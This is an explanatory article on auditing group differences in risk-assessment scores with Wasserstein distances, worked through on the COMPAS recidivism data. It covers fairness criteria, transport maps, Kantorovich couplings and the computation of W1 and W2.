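# Using Wasserstein distances to audit differences in risk-assessment scores between groups

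## Risk scores and what a fairness audit compares

A risk score is a number or category that ranks people by their predicted risk of some outcome, such as a new arrest or an unpaid loan, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Courts, lenders, insurers and benefit offices use these scores to help decide whom to release, lend to or examine more closely. Auditors check whether a scoring tool treats demographic groups differently, and an obvious first step is to compare the groups' scores.

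The simplest measure of the gap between two groups' scores is the difference between their averages, but this leaves out most of the detail about how the scores are distributed. The p-Wasserstein distance, from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport, keeps more of that detail. It is the smallest average movement of scores that would turn one group's distribution into the other's, where a larger p gives long moves more weight.

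The standard test case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool developed by Northpointe, now Equivant, that scores criminal defendants in the United States. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that made the tool famous, Northpointe derives its core scores from 137 questions that are either answered by defendants or filled in from criminal records. Defendants get separate scores for general reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. All the COMPAS figures below concern the general reoffending score, which runs from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". The score is a rank, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

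### From a score to a decision

A risk score affects a defendant only when somebody acts on it. The usual simplification of that decision is a cutoff, the score above which the decision-maker treats people as high risk. A cutoff of 4 makes every defendant who scores 5 or more high risk, while a cutoff of 7 includes only those who score 8, 9 or 10. Jeff Larson of ProPublica wrote, in a reply to a critique by the GitHub user abegong (2016), that whoever uses the score picks a threshold and that defendants above it face more consequences. Judges may weigh the score against other information and follow no fixed cutoff, but an auditor needs some such rule to count decisions.

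Often one organisation builds the score and another picks the cutoff. Building a tool requires outcome records for many people and staff to analyse them, and a vendor can spread that cost over many customers. The customer knows its own courts and has the legal power to detain or release people. In Broward County, Florida, Northpointe supplied the formula, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

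ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper for its investigation, reports that 47.5 percent of women with a high score reoffended within two years, against 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Although Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret, an outsider can still compare the scores they produce.

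In the European Union, the same split determines who has to test for group differences. The AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts. Reoffending scores of that kind are classed as high-risk instead, and the European Commission's help page, the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, gives examples from police custody, probation, prisons and criminal courts. The high-risk list in the Future of Life Institute's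 *Annex III* also covers credit scores, life and health insurance, public benefits and the screening of migrants. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of that duty to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A new provision allows deployers to process sensitive data such as race to look for bias, but does not require them to look. The United States has no federal counterpart, though New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

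### A group of ten

The few terms needed to compare two groups' scores are easiest to learn with a very small group, such as ten people with the scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7 and 9.

The group's score distribution is the share of its members who receive each score: 30 percent at 1, 10 percent at 2, 40 percent at 4, and 10 percent each at 7 and 9. An atom is a score that a positive share of the group receives. All five scores are atoms, and the atom at 4 has the largest share.

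The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(*s*), gives the share of the group with scores at or below *s*. In this group, F(1) = 0.3, F(2) = 0.4, F(3) = 0.4 because nobody scores 3, and F(4) = 0.8. If scores above a cutoff *c* count as high risk, the high-risk share of the group is 1 − F(*c*). With a cutoff of 4, this is two of the ten people, those who score 7 and 9.

The quantile function reads the same information in the other direction. For a share *u* between 0 and 1, it returns the lowest score that at least a share *u* of the group is at or below:

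Q(*u*) = the smallest *s* with F(*s*) ≥ *u*

Q(0.5) is the lowest score at which the CDF reaches at least one half. The CDF is 0.4 at scores 2 and 3 and jumps to 0.8 at 4, so Q(0.5) = 4. Q(*u*) equals 4 for every *u* above 0.4 and up to 0.8. The atom at 4 produces this flat stretch, whose length is the share of the group that scored 4.

The base rate is the share of the group in which the predicted outcome occurs. If police arrest three of the ten again within two years, the base rate is 30 percent. It would still be 30 percent if the tool had assigned the same scores to different people in the group, because it measures what happened to them rather than what the tool predicted.

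### Independence, separation and calibration

Auditors disagree about what ought to be equal between groups, and three answers dominate.

**Independence**, also called strong demographic parity, holds when score distributions are the same in all groups. The motivation is that a person's group should make no difference to their chance of scoring above a cutoff, whatever the cutoff is.

**Separation** holds when, among people with the same actual outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. It is appealing because someone who would not have reoffended should have the same chance of a high score whatever their group.

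**Calibration** holds when people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. If the scores are probabilities, that rate must also equal the score. A judge who sees a score of 7 wants it to indicate the same risk for every defendant, regardless of group.

A distance between the score distributions of two whole groups measures how far scores are from being independent of group membership. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. A calibrated tool can have a positive distance, and it must have one when the groups' base rates differ. If two groups had the same score distribution and the same outcome rate at each score, their base rates would be equal, because a group's base rate is the average of its outcome rates over its score distribution.

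Separation and calibration also conflict when base rates differ. Under separation, a given score multiplies every group's odds of the outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by the same factor. Groups that start with different odds therefore end with different odds, so the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. Only a perfect predictor avoids this conflict. Independence and separation can both hold under unequal base rates only if the score carries no information about the outcome.

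### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS was largely about separation versus calibration, though neither side used those terms at first. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, and matched them to public criminal records up to 1 April 2016. It counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor local offences. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe had written in its guide that medium and high scores are the ones that interest supervision agencies.

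ProPublica then compared the tool's errors for 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored above the cutoff (the false positive rates). Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received low scores (the false negative rates). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

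Northpointe rejected the analysis and responded with different measures. Barenstein's *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) attributes the dispute to this choice of metrics. Northpointe argued that its scores were calibrated, and good evidence supports this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, writing in The Washington Post (2016), found that white and Black defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate at each of the ten score levels. ProPublica's own counts are consistent with this, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants above the cutoff reoffended.

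Both sides had their numbers about right, which is possible because the groups' base rates differ. In the smaller data set described below, 52.3 percent of Black defendants and 39.1 percent of white defendants were arrested again within two years. If the tool had made errors at the white group's rates for everyone, about 72 percent of the Black defendants above the cutoff would have been rearrested, against 59 percent of the white defendants. Equal error rates would therefore have removed the property Northpointe was defending, that a medium or high score means about the same thing for both groups.

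None of this shows that the tool was fair. The outcome in the data is arrest, which is not the same as crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the higher base rate for Black people is partly due to policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will include that difference in policing in the risk estimates the judge sees.

### The decile table

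ProPublica compared the groups' score distributions on a narrower set of 6,172 defendants, whose scores it could match to a charge within 30 days. The sheriff's office classified 3,175 of them as Black and 2,103 as white. The counts below come from Responsibly's *Demo*, which reanalyzes ProPublica's public data with an open-source fairness toolkit. The shares and CDFs are calculated from those counts.

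| Score | Black defendants | Share | CDF | White defendants | Share | CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 605 | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 346 | 10.9% | 22.4% | 321 | 15.3% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 298 | 9.4% | 31.8% | 238 | 11.3% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 337 | 10.6% | 42.4% | 243 | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| 5 | 323 | 10.2% | 52.6% | 200 | 9.5% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 318 | 10.0% | 62.6% | 160 | 7.6% | 84.0% |
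| 7 | 343 | 10.8% | 73.4% | 113 | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| 8 | 301 | 9.5% | 82.9% | 96 | 4.6% | 94.0% |
| 9 | 317 | 10.0% | 92.9% | 77 | 3.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 227 | 7.1% | 100% | 50 | 2.4% | 100% |

The scores do not satisfy independence. With a cutoff of 4, 57.6 percent of Black defendants and 33.1 percent of white defendants are classified as high risk, a gap of 24.5 percentage points. Moving the cutoff changes the size of the gap but not its direction, because the white CDF is higher at every score from 1 to 9. The quantile functions also differ, with a median score, Q(0.5), of 5 for Black defendants and 3 for white defendants.

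The error rates in this set differ a little from ProPublica's headline figures, which come from the larger set. Responsibly reports false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 50 percent. Calibration looks slightly worse than the Post's account suggests, since 35 percent of Black defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 29 percent of white defendants with low scores. Part of this gap arises because the low band covers scores from 1 to 4. Low-scoring white defendants cluster at 1, while low-scoring Black defendants are spread almost evenly across the band, so the two groups could reoffend at different rates within it even if each score were perfectly calibrated.

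*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the two-year files contain too many reoffenders, which pushes the base rates up. The filter keeps people who either reoffended within two years or spent at least two years out of custody. Someone the county scored late in 2014 could not reach two years before the records ended, and so stays in the data only if a new arrest came first. The extra reoffenders probably raise the scores a little as well, since reoffenders tend to score higher. Matching scores to criminal records by name and date of birth is a smaller source of error. ProPublica checked a sample of 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75 percent.

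The two columns differ in shape as much as in level. Black defendants are spread almost evenly over the scale, with between 7 and 12 percent of the group at each score. White defendants are concentrated at the low scores, and the 605 with a score of 1 make up a share of their group more than twice as large as the share of Black defendants at any score.

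## Why a transport map may not exist between two groups' scores

A transport map is a rule for converting scores, such as "every 1 becomes a 2, every 2 becomes a 5" and so on, that gives one group exactly the other group's score distribution. The simplest measure of the distance between the two groups' scores would be the smallest average change in score that such a map could produce. But the 605 white defendants with a score of 1 rule out a map from white defendants' COMPAS scores to Black defendants' scores, and there is no map in the other direction either.

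### Monge's problem

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the general problem in a 1781 memoir. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) calls it the "déblai et remblai" problem, from the French for the soil that workers dig out and the embankments they build with it. Monge wanted to assign each bit of soil a destination at the lowest total cost. In an audit, the soil is the people in one group (the source) and the finished embankment is the other group's score distribution (the target). The auditor adds up the cost of imagined moves, and nobody's real score changes.

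A map *T* gives each score *s* a single new score *T*(*s*). It counts as a transport map if it meets the push-forward condition, which says that for every set of scores *B*:

share of the target group with a score in *B* = share of the source group with *T*(*s*) in *B*

When scores are discrete, we can check whether *T* is a transport map one target score at a time. If *T* maps scores of 3 and 4, and no others, to a score of 7, the source group's shares at 3 and 4 must add up to the target group's share at 7.

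Monge's problem is to find which map meeting this condition has the smallest average of |*s* − *T*(*s*)|^*p* over the source group. With *p* = 1, this is the average number of points people move. With *p* = 2, it is the average squared move, so one person moving four points counts as much as sixteen people moving one point each.

Since *T* depends only on the score, it must send everyone with the same score to the same new score. This restriction is serious when a quarter of the group has the same score, but harmless when hardly anyone shares one.

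### Scores without atoms

If the source distribution has no atoms, a transport map always exists, and a short formula gives one:

*T*(*s*) = Q_target(F_source(*s*))

The inner function gives a person's rank, which is the share of their own group with scores at or below theirs. The outer function returns the score at the same rank in the target group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, explain this with salaries. They find the fraction of a candidate's group who earn no more than the candidate, then look up the salary at that fraction in the other group.

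Suppose a tool's probability scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source group, so that F_source(*s*) = *s*. In the target group, suppose the share of people scoring at or below *s* is *s*². The target quantile function is then the square root, so the transport map is *T*(*s*) = √*s*. It moves a score of 0.25 to 0.5, because a quarter of the source group scores at or below 0.25 and a quarter of the target group scores at or below 0.5. The mean score is 1/2 in the source group and 2/3 in the target group, so the average move is 1/6.

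The formula meets the push-forward condition when the source distribution has no atoms. F_source then has no jumps, so the share of the source group whose rank is at most *u* equals *u* for every *u* between 0 and 1. A person's new score is at most *t* exactly when their rank is at most F_target(*t*), so the share of people with new scores at most *t* is F_target(*t*), which is what the condition requires.

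The formula also gives a map with the smallest total movement, because it keeps people in order. Suppose two people score 2 and 5 and must move to 4 and 9. Keeping them in order (2 to 4, 5 to 9) takes six points of movement, while crossing them takes eight. If each move is squared, the totals are 20 and 50. When each move is raised to a power *p*, crossing never lowers the total for any *p* of 1 or more, and it always raises the total for *p* above 1. With *p* = 1 the totals can be equal, as when people at 1 and 2 move to 3 and 4, so more than one map may reach the minimum. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) proves that the formula's map reaches the minimum for every power from 1 upwards when both groups' scores have densities, meaning smooth curves where the area under the curve gives the share of people in any range.

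A transport map is guaranteed to exist if the source distribution has no atoms, even if the target has them. For example, a continuous score could be mapped onto Black defendants' COMPAS scores by sending the lowest 11.5 percent of the source group to 1, the next 10.9 percent to 2, and so on. The reverse is impossible because a map must send everyone with the same score to the same value. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) cites the same existence result for data with several variables.

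### Some map, and a best map

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* distinguishes two ways Monge's problem can fail. There may be no map that satisfies the push-forward condition, or there may be many such maps but none that minimizes the objective.

The standard example in which no best map exists needs two dimensions and appears in *A numerical algorithm for L2 semi-discrete optimal transport in 3D* (2014). Soil lies along a vertical line and must be moved to two parallel lines, one on either side, with half going to each. One solution is to cut the middle line into short pieces, send them alternately left and right, and stretch each piece to twice its length. The soil has to travel sideways, and the stretching adds a little vertical movement. Shorter pieces reduce the vertical movement, so the total movement approaches a minimum as the pieces shrink. No map reaches that minimum, because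 reaching it would mean sending half the soil at every point left and half right.

If any transport map exists between two groups' scores from 1 to 10, an optimal one exists too. There are only 10^10 rules for converting ten scores to ten scores, so at least one of those that qualify must be optimal. For an atomless score, the rank formula gives an optimal map. With a single risk score, then, auditors only need to establish whether any map exists.

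### No map on the COMPAS table

With discrete scores, a transport map exists exactly when the source group's scores can be sorted into bins, one for each target score, so that the shares in each bin add up to that target score's share. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) and *Optimal transport* (2020) both state that this may be impossible.

No transport map exists from white defendants' scores to Black defendants' scores. A map must send everyone with the same score to a single score. Since 28.8 percent of white defendants have a score of 1, some score would receive at least 28.8 percent of the group, but no score holds more than 11.50 percent of Black defendants. The white defendants at score 2 (15.3 percent) or at score 4 (11.55 percent) would also be enough to rule out a map.

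An auditor who applies the rank formula anyway will get an answer, but the wrong one. The white CDF at 1 is 0.288, and the Black CDF first reaches that level at 3, so the formula sends all 605 people to 3. The rest of the scale goes wrong in a similar way:

| New score | White defendants after the formula | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 9.4% |
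| 4 | 0% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 11.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 7.1% |

The white defendants' average score rises from 3.6 to 6.1, well above the Black defendants' average of 5.3. The formula overshoots because it treats everyone with the same score as if they held the highest rank among those tied. Software may not raise an error, so it is worth checking that the converted scores have the target distribution.

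The oversized atom does not rule out a map in the other direction, from Black defendants' scores to white defendants' scores. No such map exists either, because Black defendants' atoms, though smaller, cannot be combined to match the white share at 1 exactly. Suppose a map sent the scores of *k* Black defendants to 1. Then *k*/3,175 would have to equal 605/2,103, so 2,103 × *k* = 3,175 × 605. This makes 2,103 × *k* a multiple of 3,175. Since 3,175 = 5 × 5 × 127 and 2,103 = 3 × 701 have no common factor, *k* itself would have to be a multiple of 3,175. The map would therefore have to send either none or all of the Black defendants' scores to 1, but the white share there is 28.8 percent.

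The same argument applies to any score and to maps in either direction, because no share strictly between 0 and 1 can occur in both groups. A map could therefore exist only if everyone in the target group had the same score.

The proof from the oversized atom is more robust than the arithmetic one, which depends on exact head counts. With one fewer Black defendant, both group sizes would be divisible by 3, and a share of one third could occur in both groups. There would still be no map to the white column, because no score there holds one third or two thirds of the group. The oversized atom, by contrast, reflects the tool and the population it scores. Another sample of 2,103 white defendants would typically change the 28.8 percent by about one percentage point, far too little to bring it down to 11.5 percent.

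A near match between shares can be worse than none, even when they differ only in the third decimal place. The Black defendants' scores whose shares come closest to adding up to the white share at 1 are 1, 5 and 10, which together include 915 people, or 28.82 percent. A rule built on that match would convert a score of 10, the highest risk, into a 1, the lowest.

### One-way maps and equal groups

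A map can also exist in only one direction. For example, a group of four people with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be mapped onto a group of two with scores 1 and 3 by sending 1 and 2 to 1, and 3 and 4 to 3. Each destination receives half of the larger group, and the average move is half a point, the smallest any map can achieve. No map exists in the other direction, because the person at 1 makes up half of the smaller group and each score in the larger group holds only a quarter. A distance should be the same in both directions, so the smallest average move over all maps cannot serve as a distance if a map may exist in only one direction.

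More generally, when no two people in a group share a score, a map from *n* people to *m* people exists exactly when *n* is a multiple of *m*. A map therefore always exists between groups of equal size. Each person is then 1/*n* of their group, so a transport map is a one-to-one matching, and sorting both lists of scores and pairing them in order gives an optimal one. Methods that match individuals across groups often start with this case. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019), for example, assumes equal group sizes.

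Two groups of equal size can always be matched person to person, but when people share scores, the matching may not be a map of scores, because a map must send everyone with the same score to the same place. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 2, and another three score 1, 1 and 2. Pairing them in order moves one person from 2 to 1 and leaves the other two where they are, for an average move of a third of a point. This is not a map, because the two people who scored 2 end up at different scores. The only map between these groups sends the 1 to 2 and both 2s to 1, so everyone moves a full point and the measured gap is three times as large. *Semi-Discrete approximation of Optimal Mass Transport* (2015) notes that if the source distribution is atomless, meaning that no single score is held by a positive share of the group, and the cost is continuous, then allowing people with the same score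 to be split up does not lower the minimum cost.

Published conditions for the existence of a map are sometimes too loose. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness Through Matching* that a one-to-one optimal map exists when two discrete distributions have the same number of support points (values that occur). This is true if every point has the same weight, but there is no map between the two groups in the COMPAS table, even though both use all ten scores.

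Some formulas also rely on an assumption that is easy to miss. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, write the 1-Wasserstein distance as a minimum over transport maps:

W₁ = the minimum over *T* of the average of |*s* − *T*(*s*)|

Jiang and colleagues state the map formula for scores with densities, where it is correct. In the COMPAS table, no map carries one group's scores exactly onto the other's, so applying the formula literally means taking a minimum over an empty set. They avoid this problem in their own computations on samples by using a formula that lets one person's share be split among several destinations. A reader who takes only the map formula from the paper can still run into it.

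### Workarounds

Auditors who want a map anyway have three common ways to get something close to one.

In subsampling, the auditor draws 2,103 of the 3,175 Black defendants at random and pairs them with the white defendants in order of score. This leaves out 1,072 Black defendants, about a third of the group, and the result changes from draw to draw. The change is small here because the drawn defendants' average score would typically differ from the full group's by about 0.04 points. It would be larger if one group had only a few dozen members.

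Ties remain even when the groups are the same size. In an average draw, about 242 of the 605 white defendants with a score of 1 would get partners who also scored 1, 229 would get partners who scored 2, and 134 would get partners who scored 3. Which defendant gets which partner depends on how the software orders tied records, which may just be their order in the file. Any claim about a particular pair therefore depends on that order, although the average move does not.

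The auditor can also equalise the group sizes without discarding anyone, by copying each white defendant 3,175 times and each Black defendant 2,103 times. Both lists then have 6,677,025 entries, so a one-to-one matching exists. But one defendant's copies can be matched to different scores, so the matching may not be a map between the original groups.

Chzhen and colleagues add a small random number to every score when adjusting predictions so that all groups have the same distribution. They draw the number uniformly from between −σ and σ, and suggest a σ of about 0.00001. The noise lets them prove guarantees that hold for any original scores. It barely affects the distance, because each score moves by at most σ and the average move therefore changes by at most 2σ. On the COMPAS scale, any σ below 0.5 also keeps people with different scores in their original order.

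The noise does change how ties are treated. It gives each of the 605 white defendants with a score of 1 a random rank within that group. The map then sends roughly the lowest 40 percent to about 1, the next 38 percent to about 2 and the top 22 percent to about 3. Two defendants with the same original score can therefore end up about two points apart because of a difference in the fifth decimal place, which carries no information about them.

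Adding noise does not solve the problem of unequal group sizes either. After the noise breaks the ties, there are 2,103 distinct white scores and 3,175 distinct Black scores, and 3,175 is not a multiple of 2,103. An exact map exists only between the smoothed distributions, in which each score is spread evenly over a narrow band. After the adjustment in Chzhen and colleagues, if each group's CDF is averaged over possible data sets, the largest gap between two groups' averaged CDFs is zero when the groups are the same size. For groups about the size of those in the COMPAS table, it is at most a tenth of a percentage point. The gap can be larger in any one data set, and their bound on its expected size is 13 percentage points.

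Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, also mention noise as a remedy, but only where the original scores are already finely graded. Their method assumes continuous scores, which they consider reasonable for large groups in which few people share a score. They warn that the method works badly for small groups or groups with little variation. The COMPAS groups are large enough, but their scores are not finely graded, since only ten are possible.

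Johndrow and Lum keep the original scores and randomise the target scores. For each person, they draw a rank at random from the range of ranks that the person's score covers, then look up the target score at that rank. For a white defendant with a score of 1, the range runs from 0 to 0.288. A draw of up to 0.115 gives a 1, a draw between 0.115 and 0.224 gives a 2, and anything higher gives a 3. The drawn ranks are evenly spread over the whole group, so the new scores follow the target distribution in expectation. Johndrow and Lum also prove that no other method has a lower average transport cost.

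They developed the procedure to remove information about race from the data used to predict reoffending, and tried it on criminal histories from ProPublica's Broward County files. They also explain why simply matching ranks fails for discrete variables. With a yes-or-no variable, every yes goes to one value and every no to another, so the adjusted variable is exactly as related to race as the original.

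Randomising discards nobody and adds no noise to the scores, which makes it the best of the three for an audit. But it is no longer a map, because two defendants with the same score can receive different new scores, and a second run can swap them. This would be hard to defend if a court used the new scores, since chance would separate people whom the tool had scored the same. An auditor who only wants the distance can skip the random draws and record the shares directly. Of the white defendants at 1, 40 percent stay, 38 percent go to 2 and 22 percent go to 3. Doing the same for every score produces a coupling, a joint distribution of the two groups' scores in which an atom may split.

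## Kantorovich couplings and the p-Wasserstein distance

A coupling is a table with one row for each score in the first group and one column for each score in the second. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds P_ij, the share of people who move from score *i* to score *j*. No cell may be negative, each row must add up to the first group's share at that score, and each column must add up to the second group's share. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich proposed searching over such tables in 1942. The p-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value of (Σ P_ij |*i* − *j*|^p)^(1/p) over all of them, where the sum runs over every cell.

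A transport map is a coupling with only one nonzero cell in each row. Without that restriction, an atom can split, as in the earlier example that moves three people from scores of 1, 2 and 2 to scores of 1, 1 and 2. Once we choose the share *a* who stay at 1, the totals fix every other cell:

| | To 1 | To 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | *a* | 1/3 − *a* | 1/3 |
| From 2 | 2/3 − *a* | *a* | 2/3 |
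| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

No cell can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 1/3. A coupling's average move is 1 − 2*a*, which is largest for the only transport map (*a* = 0) and smallest when we pair people in order (*a* = 1/3).

### Why a cheapest coupling exists

Two groups always have at least one coupling, although there may be no map between them. The independent coupling pairs their members at random, so each cell is the product of its row total and its column total. On the COMPAS table it moves people by 3.37 points on average. It is a poor measure of distance because it would give a positive value even between two identical groups.

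A coupling with the lowest average cost exists because the allowed tables form a closed and bounded set, and the average cost changes continuously with the cells. A continuous function on such a set always reaches its minimum. In the example above, the set is the line from *a* = 0 to *a* = 1/3, including both ends. Maps lack this guarantee, but the limit of a sequence of couplings is always a coupling. *Computational Optimal Transport* extends the argument to continuous scores on a bounded scale.

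### The linear programme and the distance

Let *a*_i be the first group's share at score *i* and *b*_j the second group's share at score *j*. The problem is then:

minimise Σ_i Σ_j P_ij |*i* − *j*|^*p*

subject to Σ_j P_ij = *a*_i for every *i*, Σ_i P_ij = *b*_j for every *j*, and P_ij ≥ 0

This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknown cells. The COMPAS version has 100 unknowns and 20 equations, one of which follows from the other 19 because both sets of shares add up to 1. A linear programme of this kind always has a solution at a corner of the allowed region, and a corner here has at most 19 nonzero cells, so at least 81 of the 100 cells can be empty.

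The p-Wasserstein distance is the *p*-th root of the minimum:

W_p = (minimum of Σ_i Σ_j P_ij |*i* − *j*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The *p*th root converts the result back to score points. If the second group's score distribution is the first group's shifted up by two points, W_p is 2 for every *p*. W_1 is also called the "earth mover's distance".

For *p* ≥ 1, W_p has the properties expected of a distance. It is symmetric, because swapping the rows and columns of a coupling reverses its direction without changing how far any probability mass moves. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, because a value of zero means that no mass moves.

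The p-Wasserstein distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from group A to group C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The proof in *Computational Optimal Transport* joins two couplings. If P is the best coupling from A to B and Q the best from B to C, the joined coupling sends a share Σ_j P_ij Q_jk / *b*_j from score *i* to score *k*, where *b*_j is B's share at score *j*. The distance calculated from this coupling is at most the sum of the other two distances, and the best coupling from A to C gives a distance no larger than that.

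The triangle inequality keeps comparisons among several groups consistent: the distance between two groups cannot exceed the sum of their distances from a third. Responsibly also gives score counts for 509 Hispanic defendants. Their W_1 distance is 0.28 from white defendants and 1.89 from Black defendants. The latter is just under 1.92, the sum of the Hispanic–white distance (0.28) and the white–Black distance (1.64).

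### Matching from the bottom

When scores lie on a single scale, nobody needs a general solver for the linear programme. A short procedure, the north-west corner rule, fills in the table from its top left corner. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Sort both groups and start at the lowest score in each.
2. Match as many people as possible between the two current scores, which is the smaller of the two unmatched shares, and enter that share in the cell.
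3. Subtract it from both sides. When a score has nobody left, go on to the next score in that group.
4. Repeat until everyone has a match.

On the COMPAS table, the first step compares the 28.8 percent of white defendants at 1 with the 11.5 percent of Black defendants at 1. It matches 11.5 percent and uses up the Black atom. The remaining white defendants at 1 take all of the Black atom at 2 (10.9 percent) and then 6.4 points of the 9.4 percent at 3. White defendants at 2 start with the 3.0 percent left over at 3. The full result is as follows, with every share a percentage of the whole group:

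| White score | Share | Matched Black scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 1 (11.5%), 2 (10.9%), 3 (6.4%) |
| 2 | 15.3% | 3 (3.0%), 4 (10.6%), 5 (1.6%) |
| 3 | 11.3% | 5 (8.5%), 6 (2.8%) |
| 4 | 11.6% | 6 (7.2%), 7 (4.3%) |
| 5 | 9.5% | 7 (6.5%), 8 (3.0%) |
| 6 | 7.6% | 8 (6.5%), 9 (1.2%) |
| 7 | 5.4% | 9 (5.4%) |
| 8 | 4.6% | 9 (3.5%), 10 (1.1%) |
| 9 | 3.7% | 10 (3.7%) |
| 10 | 2.4% | 10 (2.4%) |

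Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The table has 19 nonzero cells, the most the procedure can produce, since each step uses up at least one score and the last step uses up two. The first row is the 40, 38 and 22 percent split already described. Only the white atoms at 7, 9 and 10 are not split.

This is the monotone coupling, which keeps people in order, so no two of them cross. Uncrossing a pair leaves all the totals unchanged and, as with maps, always lowers the transport cost for *p* above 1, so an optimal coupling cannot contain a crossing.

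Only one coupling has no crossings. If the cell from 1 to 1 held less than it could, some people at 1 in the first group would move up and people from higher scores would fill some places at 1 in the second group, which is a crossing. The cell must therefore be as full as possible, as in the procedure, and the same reasoning applies to each later cell. *Extreme points of sets of probability measures and φ-divergences* (2026) states the general result, which holds for any two distributions on a line, with or without atoms.

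The monotone coupling is therefore optimal for every *p* above 1. It is also one of the optimal couplings at *p* = 1. If another coupling gave a strictly smaller expected |X − Y|^*p* at *p* = 1, it would also do so for *p* slightly above 1, because this expectation changes continuously with *p*.

### The quantile formula

The same coupling has a formula that needs no table. Line up each group from the lowest score to the highest along an interval from 0 to 1, so that each score takes up a stretch as long as its share. The monotone coupling matches people at the same position *u*, whose scores are Q_1(*u*) in the first group and Q_2(*u*) in the second. The share in a cell is the length over which that pair of scores overlaps. Adding up cost times share over all the cells therefore gives an integral:

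W_p = (∫₀¹ |Q_1(*u*) − Q_2(*u*)|^*p* d*u*)^(1/*p*)

Among white defendants, a score of 2 covers the quantile levels from 0.288 to 0.440. Among Black defendants, a score of 4 covers the levels from 0.318 to 0.424. The second interval lies inside the first, so the coupling matches all Black defendants who scored 4, who make up 10.6 percent of the Black group, with white defendants who scored 2. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), which proposes W_p as a measure of bias in model scores, gives an equivalent description using the CDFs. The share of matched pairs with a first score of at most *s* and a second score of at most *t* is the smaller of F_1(*s*) and F_2(*t*).

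In the COMPAS coupling no one moves down, and no one moves more than three points:

| Move | Share of people |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 13.9% |
| 1 point | 21.0% |
| 2 points | 52.2% |
| 3 points | 12.9% |

The average move is 0.210 × 1 + 0.522 × 2 + 0.129 × 3, so **W_1 = 1.64 deciles**. The average squared move is 0.210 × 1 + 0.522 × 4 + 0.129 × 9, or 3.46, and its square root is **W_2 = 1.86 deciles**. W_2 is larger because squaring gives the longer moves more weight.

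Two mistakes are easy to make with this formula. The first is to omit the *p*-th root. Basu and Chanda (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances*, print the formula with an extra *p*-th power, which doesn't affect W_1 but would change W_2 from 1.86 to 3.46. The second is to convert each score with the rank formula for maps and average the absolute changes. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* also gives this version, on the condition that a map exists. No map exists for the COMPAS table, and there this version gives a W_1 of 2.47, about one and a half times the correct value.

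### Checking the minimum by duality

An auditor can confirm that 1.64 is the minimum without trusting the procedure that found it. In any coupling of white with Black defendants, the average signed change in score (upward moves positive, downward moves negative) equals the difference between the two groups' average scores, 5.28 − 3.64 = 1.64. The average size of the moves cannot be smaller than the average signed change, so it is at least 1.64 in every coupling. It is exactly 1.64 in the monotone coupling because all the moves there are upward.

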